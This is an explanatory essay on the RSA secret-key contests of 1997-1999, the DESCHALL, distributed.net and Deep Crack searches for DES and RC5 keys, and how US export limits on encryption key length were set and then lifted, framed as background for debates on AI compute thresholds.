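# The RSA secret-key contests, export-grade encryption and compute thresholds for AI

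## What did US export rules limit, and why does a fixed key length weaken?

In the 1990s, how freely a company could sell encryption software abroad under US rules depended largely on the length of the software's secret key. Between 1997 and 1999, volunteers and one purpose-built machine found keys of the lengths that mattered under those rules, in public contests set by the company RSA Data Security. Some writers on AI policy now cite the contests as a warning about compute thresholds, the amounts of training computation above which certain laws place duties on an AI model or its developer.

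### Keys and brute-force search

A cipher is a procedure for scrambling a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The key is a secret number, and in the ciphers at issue here the same number encrypts the message and decrypts it. Attackers often know the procedure, so secrecy has to rest on the key. Its length, counted in bits (binary digits), fixes how many keys there are to choose from, and each added bit doubles that number. For a key of n bits:

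number of possible keys = 2^n

An attacker who finds no flaw in the cipher can still try possible keys one after another until one decrypts the message. This is a brute-force search, and it resembles dialling every combination on a safe. The right key may turn up early or late, but on average the attacker has to try half of them:

expected time = 2^(n−1) / keys tried per second

*Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) gives a realistic speed for the mid-1990s. Its estimates assume a $200 chip that could test 30 million keys per second for the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key that the US government adopted in 1977. The chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), whose circuits the buyer configures after purchase. At that speed, one chip would need the following times.

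| Key length | Possible keys | Average number of trials | Average time for one chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 550 billion | 5 hours |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 36 quadrillion | 38 years |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 9 quintillion | 9,700 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.7 × 10^38 | 1.8 × 10^23 years |

A search also divides almost perfectly among chips. Each chip can test its own share of the keys and doesn't need to communicate with the others until one of them finds the answer, so spending twice as much on chips halves the search time. The search that would take one chip 38 years takes a thousand chips two weeks.

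Better hardware tries more keys per second. Blaze and colleagues used Moore's law as a rule of thumb, taking it to mean that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every 18 months. Each doubling halves the search time, which offsets one bit of key length. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits than a 40-bit key, so there are 2^16, or 65,536, times as many possible keys, and searchers need 16 doublings, or 24 years, to make up the difference. If the rule had held exactly, finding a 56-bit key in 2020 would have cost as much as finding a 40-bit key did in 1996. By the same reckoning, making up the difference between 56 and 128 bits would take 108 years.

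So a cipher with a fixed key length weakens even if nobody learns anything new about it. A longer key counters this, and encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. Key length sets only an upper limit on strength, though, because a mathematical shortcut would let an attacker break the cipher with less work than trying every key. Public-key ciphers, which use one key to encrypt and another to decrypt, have known shortcuts, so they need keys of hundreds or thousands of bits, and their key lengths can't be compared directly with the ones above.

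### The rules in January 1997

DES, which used 56-bit keys, was the domestic standard. The government used it for sensitive but unclassified data, as did many businesses, and Americans were free to use any stronger cipher at home. Export-grade encryption was the weaker kind that US software firms could sell abroad without much trouble, in practice limited to 40-bit keys.

The 40-bit limit came out of a political bargain. Encryption was on the US Munitions List, which the State Department administers, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for signals intelligence, reviewed requests to export it and routinely turned them down. After Representative Mel Levine introduced a bill to free the export of commercially available encryption, the NSA agreed in July 1992 to allow the export of two ciphers that RSA Data Security licensed, as Reason's *Code Words* (1992) reported. Under the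 terms described in the National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), mass-market software that used these ciphers, RC2 and RC4, with 40-bit keys moved to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses and needed only one government review. Stronger products could be exported in limited cases. Software built only for banking could have keys of any length, and US-controlled firms could generally get licences for their own offices abroad. Commerce Under Secretary William Reinsch told the Senate in *New Directions in Commercial Encryption Policy* (1996) that the government generally allowed the export of DES only for financial institutions.

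In a memorandum of 15 November 1996, President Clinton ordered the transfer of commercial encryption from the State Department's Munitions List to a civilian list controlled by the Commerce Department. Executive Order 13026, Clinton's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), issued the same day, set the terms of Commerce's control and gave the Justice Department a part in reviewing licences. Encryption designed for military use stayed on the Munitions List. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996) states that the transfer did not decontrol any of the items.

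The Commerce Department's rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), took effect on 30 December. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, unless their product qualified for easier treatment. Mass-market software that used RC2 or RC4 with a key of at most 40 bits went through one review, which took seven working days. The firm had to encrypt a test message from the department to prove that the program contained the approved cipher, and the program had to prevent users from altering the encryption. After the review, the firm could export the program much like any other software.

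Products with key recovery could be exported with keys of any length. Key recovery lets authorities obtain the key to encrypted data. The Bureau required the encryption to stay inoperable until the key was recoverable, and the output to identify the agent who held the key. That agent had to hand over the key within two hours of a lawful government request, whether or not the user cooperated or knew. A company could act as agent for its own keys if the Bureau approved.

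The rule also temporarily allowed 56-bit encryption. Until 31 December 1998, a firm could export DES or something equally strong without key recovery if it filed a plan to build or market products with key recovery. Permission lasted six months, and renewal depended on meeting the plan's milestones. John Deutch, then director of central intelligence, had proposed the six-month term in *Modifications to Encryption Proposal* (1996), a memorandum to Vice President Al Gore, who had asked for changes that would reduce the harm to law enforcement. Gore's *Statement of the Vice President* (1996) said that the allowance would end after two years. The January 1997 rule thus raised the limit for cooperating firms and scheduled its return to 40 bits. By the end of September 1997, 40 companies had filed plans and the Bureau of Export Administration had approved 32 of them, according to the Bureau's *Encryption*.

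The rules covered only exports, but they also affected products sold in the United States. Matt Blaze, a cryptographer at AT&T, told a Senate subcommittee that many US firms found it too difficult to maintain two versions of a program, so they sold the export-length version to everyone (*Testimony of Dr. Matthew Blaze*, 1996). According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*, the administration had no power over domestic use, so it used export controls to try to influence domestic products.

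### The government's reasons

Officials did not defend 40-bit keys as good security. After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council found that the export controls had two main purposes. The first was to delay the worldwide spread of strong encryption. Senior intelligence officials expected that spread to erode their ability to intercept messages in the long run, whatever they did. The second was to monitor and influence the commercial development of cryptography, which the controls made possible by requiring every exporter to submit its product for review.

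In *Impact of Encryption on Law Enforcement and Public Safety* (1996), FBI Director Louis Freeh told senators about a drug investigation in which a suspect's telephone encryption device had frustrated a court-ordered wiretap. He also cited the spy Aldrich Ames, whose Soviet handlers had instructed him to encrypt computer files. Freeh argued that a search warrant has no practical value if the police cannot read what they seize. He supported strong encryption for commerce as long as it came with key escrow, an older term for roughly the same thing as key recovery.

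Freeh accepted that some criminals would use other encryption, but expected most people, criminals included, to use whatever was cheap, widespread and compatible with the systems of banks and other legitimate organisations. Blaze thought evasion was too easy to count on that. A user could encrypt a message with a private key before passing it through the approved system, so the key the authorities recovered would reveal only text that was still encrypted. Blaze also warned that an office holding thousands of keys and answering requests within two hours would make mistakes and attract thieves. In 1994 Blaze had found a way to defeat the recovery feature of the government's own Escrowed Encryption Standard, on which the NSA's Clipper chip relied.

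Officials and industry also disagreed about foreign competition. The Commerce Department and the NSA bought and examined 28 foreign encryption products for a joint study. Reinsch reported that US makers of general-purpose software had few viable foreign rivals, though makers of specialised security software did face them. In the executive order, Clinton determined that exports could do harm even where comparable products existed abroad, and that the evidence was too secret for a court to review.

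As computers got faster, a 40-bit limit on key length left users less protected, because people with far smaller budgets than an intelligence agency's could also read their messages. The limit still worked for the agency, whose own searches also became cheaper.

### What cryptographers had worked out by January 1996

The paper by Blaze and colleagues examined how small those budgets had become. Its seven authors included Whitfield Diffie, who had helped invent public-key cryptography, and Ronald Rivest, who designed RC4. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members wanted looser controls, paid for the one-day meeting in Chicago that led to the paper. That funding is a reason to check the numbers, which is easy to do with the formula above and the paper's figures for price and speed per chip.

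| Attacker | Budget | Equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key | Bits needed in late 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hacker | Tiny | Idle computers | 1 week | Infeasible | 45 |
| Casual hacker | $400 | FPGA | 5 hours | 38 years | 50 |
| Small business | $10,000 | FPGAs | 12 minutes | 556 days | 55 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | FPGAs | 24 seconds | 19 days | 60 |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | Custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours | 60 |
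| Big company | $10 million | Custom chips | 0.005 seconds | 6 minutes | 70 |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | Custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds | 75 |

With the hardware cost spread over three years of continuous use, the FPGAs would find 40-bit keys for eight cents each and DES keys for about $5,000 each. Custom chips reduced the cost of a DES key to $38. The authors concluded that 40 bits gave "virtually no protection" and that DES was increasingly inadequate, and they recommended at least 75 bits for data that needed protection at the time. For new systems, they added 14 bits to allow for 20 years of Moore's law and arrived at 90. Applying the same correction backwards, they estimated that DES's 56 bits had given about as much protection in 1975 as 70 bits did in 1996.

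People had already broken 40-bit keys in practice. In the summer of 1995 the programmer Hal Finney challenged readers of a mailing list to decrypt a session protected by 40-bit RC4. Clayton records in *Brute force attacks on cryptographic keys* that one successful search covered just over half the keys in eight days at an average of 850,000 per second, almost exactly as the formula predicts. For 56-bit keys there were only calculations. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had published a design in 1977 for a $20 million machine that would find one DES key a day, and by 1993 Michael Wiener had a detailed design for a $1 million machine that would find one in three and a half hours, but nobody had publicly built either.

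In June 1996 an unsigned paper, apparently from the NSA, circulated among members of Congress. According to the paper, the estimates left out about $10 million in development costs for a first machine, the connections between chips and the heat from the chips would limit the machine's size, and custom chips typically cost $1,000 rather than $10. Blaze and Diffie (1996), in *NSA response to key length report*, answered that the chips in a key search don't need to communicate and could be in different cities. The $10 figure came from a manufacturer's quotation for Wiener's chip.

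The criticism is partly right about the cheaper equipment. Clayton judged the FPGA speeds optimistic, and cites a study by Ian Goldberg and David Wagner that put the price of the chips needed to find one DES key a year at $45,000, several times what the 1996 table implies. But an error of that size is equivalent to only two or three bits of key length. Even the NSA's chip price makes less difference than it seems to. At $1,000 each, $300,000 buys 300 custom chips, which at the paper's speed would find a DES key in about a week on average, excluding development costs. The unsigned paper also gave a figure from experience, that a $30 million Cray supercomputer could search the 56-bit keys in less than 453 days. The Cray is a general-purpose machine poorly suited to the job, but with equal time per trial it would get through the 40-bit keys in ten minutes.

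## How were the keys found, and what did it cost?

RSA Data Security's contests replaced the disputed estimates for 56-bit keys with results. The first search for a DES key took months, and by January 1999 one took less than a day.

### The contests

The idea came from Peter Trei, a programmer who did not yet work for RSA. Trei (1998) recalled that in July 1996 the fastest free DES program he knew of could test about 9,000 keys per second on a 90 MHz Pentium, which looked much too slow. He rewrote the code for the Pentium and on 1 October proposed a challenge in a mailing-list post, *Can we kill single DES?* (1996). The temporary 56-bit export allowance was on its way, and he wanted to show that 56 bits were too few. At Ronald Rivest's suggestion, he took the idea to RSA's president, Jim Bidzos, who agreed to sponsor it, according to Trei's *DES: Thank you!* (1997).

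RSA sold encryption, so it stood to gain if customers moved to longer keys or if the export limits were loosened. In its announcement, which Baldwin (1997) posted as *RSA Announces New "DES Challenge"*, RSA said that better systems than DES were both needed and available. Its commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about its commentary, but hardly affects the results, because anyone could check a winning key by decrypting the message with it.

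On 28 January 1997 RSA put 13 encrypted messages on its website. One used DES. The other 12 used RC5, a cipher that Rivest had designed in 1994 and that lets the user choose the key length. Their keys ranged from 40 to 128 bits in steps of eight. RSA published the initialization vector with each message. This is a random number that the cipher mixes into the first block of text, and it doesn't need to be secret. The first person to send in the right key won. Contestants knew the opening words of each message, so they could test a key by decrypting the beginning and looking for those words.

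Some critics objected that real eavesdroppers don't get such help. The volunteers who found the 48-bit key replied in their *Distributed Internet Crack Information Page* (1997) that emails and secure web sessions also start with predictable headers in public formats. They conceded that intelligence agencies often have to handle messages whose origin and cipher they don't know.

The volunteers had a precedent in the 1995 searches for 40-bit keys, which targeted sessions protected by SSL, the security protocol of Netscape's web browser. After the eight-day search, Hal Finney set a second challenge, and about 200 people solved it in 31.8 hours. A central server divided the keys among them but had trouble keeping track of which keys had been searched. Clayton records that when the search ended, the server had assigned 22% of the keys to people who had not sent back results.

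### What the searchers achieved

| Contest | Key length | Key found | Time | Method | Scale | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC5-40 | 40 bits | 28 January 1997 | 3.5 hours | Ian Goldberg, with networked workstations | 259 machines | $1,000 |
| RC5-48 | 48 bits | 10 February 1997 | 13 days | Volunteers coordinated from Zurich | About 5,000 machines at once | $5,000 |
| DES | 56 bits | 17 June 1997 | 140 days from the opening | DESCHALL volunteers | Up to 14,000 internet addresses a day | $10,000 |
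| RC5-56 | 56 bits | October 1997 | 250 days | distributed.net volunteers | Tens of thousands of machines | $10,000 |
| DES II-1 | 56 bits | February 1998 | 39 days | distributed.net volunteers | Peak of 34 billion keys per second | $5,000 |
| DES II-2 | 56 bits | July 1998 | 56 hours | Deep Crack | 1,728 custom chips | $10,000 |
| DES III | 56 bits | January 1999 | 22 hours 15 minutes | Deep Crack and distributed.net | Nearly 100,000 PCs plus the chips | $10,000 |
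| RC5-64 | 64 bits | July 2002 | 4 years 9 months | distributed.net volunteers | 331,252 volunteers | $10,000 |

The recorded times depend partly on luck. In DES II-1, distributed.net, a volunteer network formed the year before, tested 88% of the keys before it reached the right one, according to the statistics that Trei (1998) forwarded. Deep Crack, a purpose-built machine, tested only a quarter of the keys in DES II-2, and the joint search in DES III tested only 22%. At the searchers' average speeds, a typical DES key would have taken 22 days to find in early 1998, four and a half days that July and 50 hours in January 1999. This fall is steep, but less steep than the one in the table.

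The volunteers took years to find the 64-bit key. ITPro Today's *64-bit RC5 Algorithm Finally Cracked* (2002) reported that the winning key arrived on 14 July 2002, but that nobody noticed until 12 August because of a software fault. In *RSA's RC5-64 Secret Key Challenge has been solved* (2002), Trei, by then an RSA employee, expected the 72-bit key to take several centuries at the network's speed at the time. RSA ended the contests in 2007, but distributed.net kept searching and offered its own $4,000 prize. By 1 January 2026 it had tested 15.2% of the 72-bit keys. It has lately been covering about two percentage points a year, and at that rate testing all the remaining keys would take another 43 years.

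### How volunteers shared a search

Rocke Verser, a contract programmer in Colorado, organised DESCHALL, the team that found the first DES key. Curtin and Dolske, who helped Verser run the system, describe it in *A Brute Force Search of DES Keyspace* (1998). A volunteer installed a small program, the client, which requested work from the team's server over the internet. The server recorded which keys the clients had tested and replied with a new block of keys to test. The client then decrypted the start of RSA's message with each key in the block. If none of them worked, the client reported this and received another block.

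Each client adjusted the size of its blocks until a block took about half an hour. Most blocks held between four million and a billion keys. With each report, the client sent intermediate values from its calculations so the server could check that it had done the work. The client used only processor time that the volunteer's other programs left idle, so the average computer tested more keys at weekends.

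The server's workload was light because it handled only short messages. For most of the contest it was an old PC on a 28.8 kilobit-per-second connection, and it easily handled about 10,000 clients. DESCHALL grew from fewer than 1,000 computers a day in early April to nearly 14,000 at its peak in June, when it was testing seven billion keys per second.

Because the client contained DES, export rules led the team to offer it only in the United States and Canada. A rival Swedish team, SolNET, could distribute its program worldwide and had tested almost 10 quadrillion keys by the end, according to *DESCHALL Press Release*, posted by Gering (1997).

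Better programming also made a large difference. The computer that found the key was a 90 MHz Pentium testing about 250,000 keys per second, nearly 28 times the speed Trei had calculated for the same kind of processor a year earlier. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, each using a smaller key derived from the main one. Trei cut the work of deriving these smaller keys from 80% of the total to less than 5%, and Verser and others found how to test a key with fewer than 12 rounds of computation. Trei had started with a general-purpose program that wasn't designed for searching, which left plenty of room for improvement. Even so, a 28-fold speed-up offsets almost five bits of key length and is equivalent to about seven years of progress under Moore's law.

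The search cost very little money because it used computers that were already there and mostly switched on. DESCHALL paid $4,000 of the prize to Michael Sanders, who ran the winning client at a company in Salt Lake City. The search still took a lot of computing, equal to about 560 years on a single 200 MHz Pentium. Blaze and colleagues had listed a 56-bit search on idle computers as infeasible for a casual hacker, and it remained infeasible for a hacker working alone.

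### Two disputed figures about DESCHALL

DESCHALL searched 17,731,502,968,143,872 keys, or 24.6% of the total, according to the team's data sheet, which Gering reproduces. This exact count resolves a disagreement between published accounts, since Clayton gives 51.8% and others give about a quarter.

The larger figure seems to come from a page for general readers, Interhack's *What DESCHALL Means*, which gives the number of keys tried as 37,350,551,110,358,107. That number is the winning key itself, converted from binary to decimal. It would equal the number of keys tried only if the team had counted up from zero without skipping any. Clayton's average speed of 4.8 billion keys per second depends on the same number, so it is about double the true speed. The confusion may have lasted because a similar statement is true of all the teams worldwide. In the announcement that Borg (1997) forwarded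 in *Deschall Fwd*, Verser wrote that they had together searched over half the keys, and that DESCHALL had searched less than a quarter.

Verser's team, DESCHALL, reported the key on 17 June, 140 days after the contest opened on 28 January and 119 days after the team announced its project on 18 February. RSA's status page also gave 140 days, as McLellan (1997) confirmed in a mailing-list exchange. The usual figure for the length of the search, however, is 96 days, which EFF (1999) also gives. That count probably starts with the release of version 0.214 of the team's client, the version that found the key, although none of the team's documents explains the figure. The team built that version on 12 March, one day before a 96-day count would begin, and Verser (1997), in *DESCHALL v0.214 now available*, invited volunteers to download it that month.

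The longer count was a political disadvantage for DES's critics because, according to McLellan, many people in industry took 140 days and thousands of machines as evidence that DES was secure. RSA designed its next contests to reward speed. Under the rules quoted in McLellan's *DES Challenge II* (1997), a winner received $10,000 for taking at most a quarter of the previous winner's time and $5,000 for taking at most half. RSA set the time to beat in the first round at 90 days, so distributed.net's 39 days earned $5,000.

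### How Deep Crack worked

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil-liberties group, wanted to answer critics of the published designs for key-search machines. John Gilmore of EFF raised $250,000, and the cryptographer Paul Kocher's company designed the system. *Breaking DES* (Kocher, 1999) explains how it ran.

1. An ordinary PC gave each search unit, a small DES circuit, its own range of keys.
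2. The unit decrypted the first eight bytes of the message with one key. If the result contained a byte that could not appear in the expected text, the unit moved on to the next key.
3. If all eight bytes were possible, the unit decrypted a second block with the same key.
4. If that block passed as well, the unit stopped. The PC, which kept checking all the units, tested the key properly and restarted the unit if the key was wrong.

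With this method, the searchers didn't need to know any of the message's words. If they knew only that the message was ordinary text, about 70 million wrong keys out of 72 quadrillion would pass both tests, and the PC could check those. That weakens the objection that the contests depended on known opening words.

Each chip held 24 search units running at 40 MHz. A unit needed 16 clock cycles per key, one for each round of DES, so it tested 2.5 million keys per second and a whole chip tested 60 million. In the contest, the machine used 1,728 chips. A manufacturing fault affected some units, and the PC bypassed the ones that failed its tests, leaving 37,050 that worked. Together they tested 92.6 billion keys per second. The formula for the average search time then gives:

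2^55 / 92.6 billion keys per second ≈ 389,000 seconds ≈ 108 hours

Deep Crack found the key in 56 hours, after trying a quarter of the possible keys rather than the average of half. Trying them all would have taken nine days. A machine of the same speed would find a 40-bit key in an average of six seconds.

The budget was $80,000 for the labour of AWT, the company that built the machine, and $130,000 for chips and other materials. Kocher's company donated its time, so the full cost was higher, but still far below the $10 million in development costs predicted in the unsigned paper of 1996. The chips ran dangerously hot until the team lowered their voltage, and the machine tripped the circuit breakers at EFF's offices.

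The cryptographers had, however, underestimated the cost. Materials, including the boards, cost roughly $70 per chip. Blaze and colleagues had assumed $10, and the unsigned paper's figure was $1,000. Spread over three years of continuous use, the $210,000 budget comes to about $860 per DES key, compared with $38 in the 1996 estimate.

That error corresponds to between four and five bits of key length. Part of it comes from the team's choices to save money, such as reusing an existing circuit design and using a cheap manufacturing process. Kocher estimated that doubling the budget of such a machine would make it four times as fast. On that assumption, he estimated that a machine that could find 64-bit keys just as quickly would cost $3.36 million.

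In DES III, Deep Crack and nearly 100,000 volunteer PCs searched together. They averaged 199 billion keys per second, according to Schear's *DES Cracked in 22 hrs 30 mins* (1999), and one of Deep Crack's chips found the key. Clayton attributes 89 billion of those keys per second to Deep Crack, so a machine that cost under $250,000 did about four-fifths as much work as all the volunteers' PCs combined.

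### Why 56 bits fell within months

Moore's law alone would have taken 24 years to close the gap between 40-bit and 56-bit keys for searchers who put in the same effort. DESCHALL put in far more effort than Goldberg and found a 56-bit key less than five months after he found the 40-bit one.

DESCHALL tested about 52,000 times as many keys as Goldberg had. Its search, counted from the February announcement, lasted some 800 times as long and ran on average 64 times as fast. The longer duration therefore contributed more than the pooling of machines, although without pooling the search would have taken over 20 years. Special hardware played no part in the first DES result, but it mattered a year later, when Deep Crack reduced the typical search from weeks to days.

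The comparison slightly favours the DES search, since Caronni and Robshaw (1997) estimate in *How Exhausting is Exhaustive Search?* that a computer can test a DES key two to four times as fast as an RC5 key. But volunteers also found the 56-bit RC5 key in October, less than nine months after the contests opened. In the earlier 48-bit search, the rate of testing doubled about every three days towards the end as news of it spread. Caronni and Robshaw calculated that finding a 56-bit RC5 key would take almost three and a half years at that search's final rate, but about four months with ten times the computing power. The actual search time was between these two estimates.

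All of these results concern key length. The searchers found no flaw in the design of DES or RC5, and Kocher noted that brute force was still the only practical attack on DES after more than 23 years of research. Brute force was still far from breaking Triple DES, which applies DES three times with at least two different keys. Kocher calculated that a machine would have to be 2^56 times as large as Deep Crack to search the Triple DES keys in the same time.

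## Did the contests end the export limits?

The United States dropped most of its limits on key length within a year of the last DES contest. Critics of the limits had been citing the contest results since 1997, but the officials who lifted the limits gave other reasons, several of them unrelated to how fast anyone could find a key.

### How the government lifted the limits

The temporary allowance for 56-bit exports was due to end on 31 December 1998, so the government had to decide by then whether to return to the 40-bit limit. On 16 September it made the allowance permanent and dropped the demand for key-recovery plans. According to the White House's *Administration Updates Encryption Policy* (1998), firms could export 56-bit products after a single technical review. They could also send encryption of any strength to the foreign subsidiaries of US companies, and to insurers, health organisations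 and online merchants in the 45 countries where banks could already buy it.

On 3 December the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses, agreed to free all encryption up to 56 bits and mass-market products up to 64 bits. Mass-market software had been exempt from the common controls, so the 64-bit limit was a new restriction on it. The Commerce Department welcomed the closing of "a significant loophole" (USIS Washington File, *U.S. Praises Encryption Controls Decision*, 1998). Mass-market hardware had never been exempt, so the change loosened the rules for it. The German government called the outcome a relaxation and stressed that it included no key recovery (*German Government Declares Victory over US at Wassenaar*, 1998).

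In September 1999 the White House announced that firms would be able to export encryption with keys of any length to all but seven countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration issued the rule, *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), on 14 January. It covered sales to individuals, companies and other non-government buyers. According to the Congressional Research Service, products still had to pass a technical review, exporters had to report where the products went, and sales to foreign governments still needed a licence. Later that year the government stopped distinguishing between government and private buyers in the European Union and eight other countries.

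| Decision | Date | Latest DES contest result | Time since that result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US frees 56-bit exports permanently | 16 September 1998 | Deep Crack, 56 hours | Two months |
| Wassenaar members free 56-bit products and set a 64-bit line for the mass market | 3 December 1998 | Deep Crack, 56 hours | Four and a half months |
| White House announces the end of most key-length limits | September 1999 | Deep Crack and distributed.net, 22 hours 15 minutes | Eight months |
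| Commerce Department issues the rule | 14 January 2000 | Deep Crack and distributed.net, 22 hours 15 minutes | Just under a year |

The first decision came two months after Deep Crack found its key, but the talks that led to it began in early March 1998, four months before Deep Crack's result. The talks started soon after distributed.net's 39-day search, so the earlier contests may have influenced them. The approaching deadline would have forced a decision that autumn anyway. The contests can't explain the original move from 40 to 56 bits, because Gore announced it in October 1996, before RSA had opened them.

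### Both sides cited the contests

On 26 June 1997, nine days after DESCHALL reported its key, FBI Director Louis Freeh and NSA Deputy Director William Crowell testified in a closed session of the House Committee on International Relations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Overview*, the opening chapter of its book on Deep Crack, quotes from the censored transcript. Freeh argued that a search needing thousands of computers and four months would be useless in a kidnapping. Crowell said that DESCHALL's search had taken 78,000 computers 96 days, and that a search on the same scale would have taken 7,000 years for a 64-bit key.

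Crowell's figure is about 100 times too high. A 64-bit key has eight more bits than a DES key, so the calculation is:

96 days × 2^8 = 24,576 days ≈ 67 years

Crowell's figure for 128-bit keys, 8.6 trillion times the age of the universe, is too high by about the same factor, so one mistake probably caused both errors. Volunteers later found a 64-bit RC5 key in under five years.

Robert Litt of the Justice Department made the same argument to senators in March 1998. He told them that 14,000 computers had taken more than four months to find a 56-bit key, and that the FBI had no such resources (Litt, 1998, *Testimony of Robert S. Litt*). The example was already out of date, since distributed.net had finished a 39-day search the month before. Litt's better point was that adding bits to a key is far easier than adding computing power. Even if the police could search for DES keys, criminals could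 switch to 128-bit encryption, which was already becoming common.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that all these estimates assumed general-purpose computers, which are badly suited to the work. It accused the officials of lying or incompetence, and gave their statements as a reason for building Deep Crack. So there is good evidence that the policy debate helped produce a contest result, but weaker evidence that the contests influenced the debate.

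The House Committee on International Relations was considering the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill, which would have removed most controls on commercial encryption exports. In its report, *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997), the committee argued that DESCHALL's success in one of the contests "clearly demonstrates the anachronistic nature of current U.S. law". It pointed out that the key was found on the same day that senators introduced a rival bill with a 56-bit limit.

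According to this committee's report, members voted 22 to 13 against an amendment that would have let the president block exports on national-security grounds, and then endorsed the bill. That contradicts the Electronic Frontier Foundation's claim that the committee had "gutted" the bill after hearing Freeh and Crowell. The National Security and Intelligence committees added the restrictions that reversed parts of the bill.

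Two years later the committee reused its argument for a new version of the bill. The House Committee on International Relations' *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1999) has almost the same passage, with the search time changed to less than 24 hours. The committee credited "computers linked across the Internet" and left out Deep Crack, which had done nearly half the work. It also updated the contest result without rethinking the text around it, complaining that 56-bit exports still depended on promises of key recovery, a condition the White House had dropped ten months earlier.

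Other supporters of the bill made their case without relying on the contests. The background section of the House Committee on Commerce's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1997) argues mainly that the controls hurt US manufacturers without meeting the needs of the police. The House Committee on the Judiciary's *Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act* (1999) bases its case against export controls on foreign products and on how easily people could evade the rules. Industry groups did use the contest results. According to the Congressional Research Service, they welcomed the government's decision to free 56-bit exports but said that 56-bit encryption had already been broken.

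### The other pressures on the government

Nobody mentioned the contests at the White House's *Press Briefing by the Vice President, Deputy Chief of Staff John Podesta* (1998), where officials presented the September decision. The officials talked about electronic commerce, privacy and national security. Podesta, who had helped run the policy review, credited talks with industry and named two groups. One was Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition formed in March to lobby against the controls. It had more than 100 member companies and organisations, including Microsoft and the National Rifle Association. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre added that the military itself needed strong encryption, because 95% of its communications travelled over public networks.

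This silence doesn't rule out an influence from the contests. The administration had spent a year telling Congress how hard DES was to break, and had little reason to draw attention to a machine that had just broken it in 56 hours. But the people who made the decision spoke publicly about industry's role, while the contests' role has to be inferred.

Congress was also pressing for change. By 1999 the SAFE bill had 257 co-sponsors, a majority of the House. Five committees had approved conflicting versions, and the bill was still in the Rules Committee when the White House announced the end of most limits that September. The SAFE bill never became law. In the Senate, John McCain had sponsored the 1997 bill with the 56-bit limit, but in 1999 he co-sponsored one that would have raised the limit to 64 bits immediately. It would also have allowed exports of products using the government's planned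 replacement for DES, which had a 128-bit key.

Much of the support for these bills came from concern about foreign competition. A 1997 survey by the company Trusted Information Systems found 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries, and a George Washington University study counted more than 800 from 35 countries in June 1999. At least 167 of those used strong encryption, but the International Relations committee wrongly reported that all of them did. Officials replied that foreign products were not widely used and that some were weaker than advertised, so a count of products overstates the competition. Still, the rules were becoming easier to get around. In March 1998 the US firm Network Associates arranged for a Swiss company to develop a version of its 128-bit program PGP from specifications in a printed book, which anyone could legally export.

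The government's plan for key recovery was also failing. Commerce Secretary William Daley said in 1998 that the policy was right but its implementation had failed. The plan depended on other countries imposing similar systems, because buyers could otherwise choose foreign products whose keys US agencies could not obtain. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development neither endorsed nor rejected the idea in its 1997 guidelines, the European Commission expressed strong reservations, and several governments relaxed or abandoned their own key-recovery laws. Once key recovery was unlikely to be widely adopted, the government gained less from restricting the export of longer keys.

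The National Research Council also supported relaxing the export limits before anyone had publicly found a DES key. In May 1996 it recommended making DES products easy to export and loosening the controls step by step, without abolishing them. The September 1998 decision came close to that advice, and the January 2000 rule went well beyond it.

The courts also threatened the controls. Daniel Bernstein, a professor at the University of Illinois, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1996 Judge Marilyn Patel ruled that source code is speech, and that requiring a licence to publish it was an unconstitutional prior restraint. An appeals court agreed in May 1999, four months before the White House announcement. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, lost a similar case in July 1998 and won his appeal in April 2000, too late to influence the new rule.

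The January 2000 rule freed source code that its authors made public without charging royalties. That met part of Bernstein's complaint. The cases are a likely cause of the change, but so is pressure from industry and privacy groups, which had criticised an earlier draft for lacking the provision.

The contests best explain why 56 bits did not last as a compromise. A company could hardly advertise 56-bit encryption as secure after a civil-liberties group had found a DES key in 56 hours. The contests explain much less well why the government dropped the limit instead of raising it again. On their own, the results supported longer keys, perhaps the 75 or 90 bits that Blaze and colleagues had recommended. Foreign products and the failure of key recovery were arguments against having any limit.

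The results might even have made it easier to allow 56-bit exports. If a $250,000 machine could find DES keys, then DES was little obstacle to the NSA, and the agency would lose less from its sale abroad than officials had implied. This reasoning would fit the purpose of the controls, but no official gave it at the September 1998 briefing.

### What raising the limits achieved

Moving from 40 to 56 bits offset 24 years of Moore's law, but that wasn't enough because 40 bits had been so weak. Moving from 56 to 64 bits multiplied the number of possible keys by 256, which offset another 12 years.

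The Internet Architecture Board (IAB), which oversees the development of internet standards, thought that 64 bits was still too few. Its *1998 Statements on Cryptography* (1998) estimated that a company or criminal organisation could find a 64-bit key in less than a day for about $2,500, after a modest investment in equipment. The board did not explain how it reached this figure, but it is close to what the 1996 estimate for custom chips implies. That estimate was $38 per DES key, which becomes about $2,400 after multiplying by 256 for the eight extra bits and dividing by four for three years of Moore's law.

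Deep Crack had shown that such estimates were too low. Kocher put the price of a machine that could find 64-bit keys as quickly as Deep Crack found DES keys at $3.36 million. That works out at about $14,000 per key over three years. A criminal would pay that only for a valuable message, but many commercial secrets are worth more than that.

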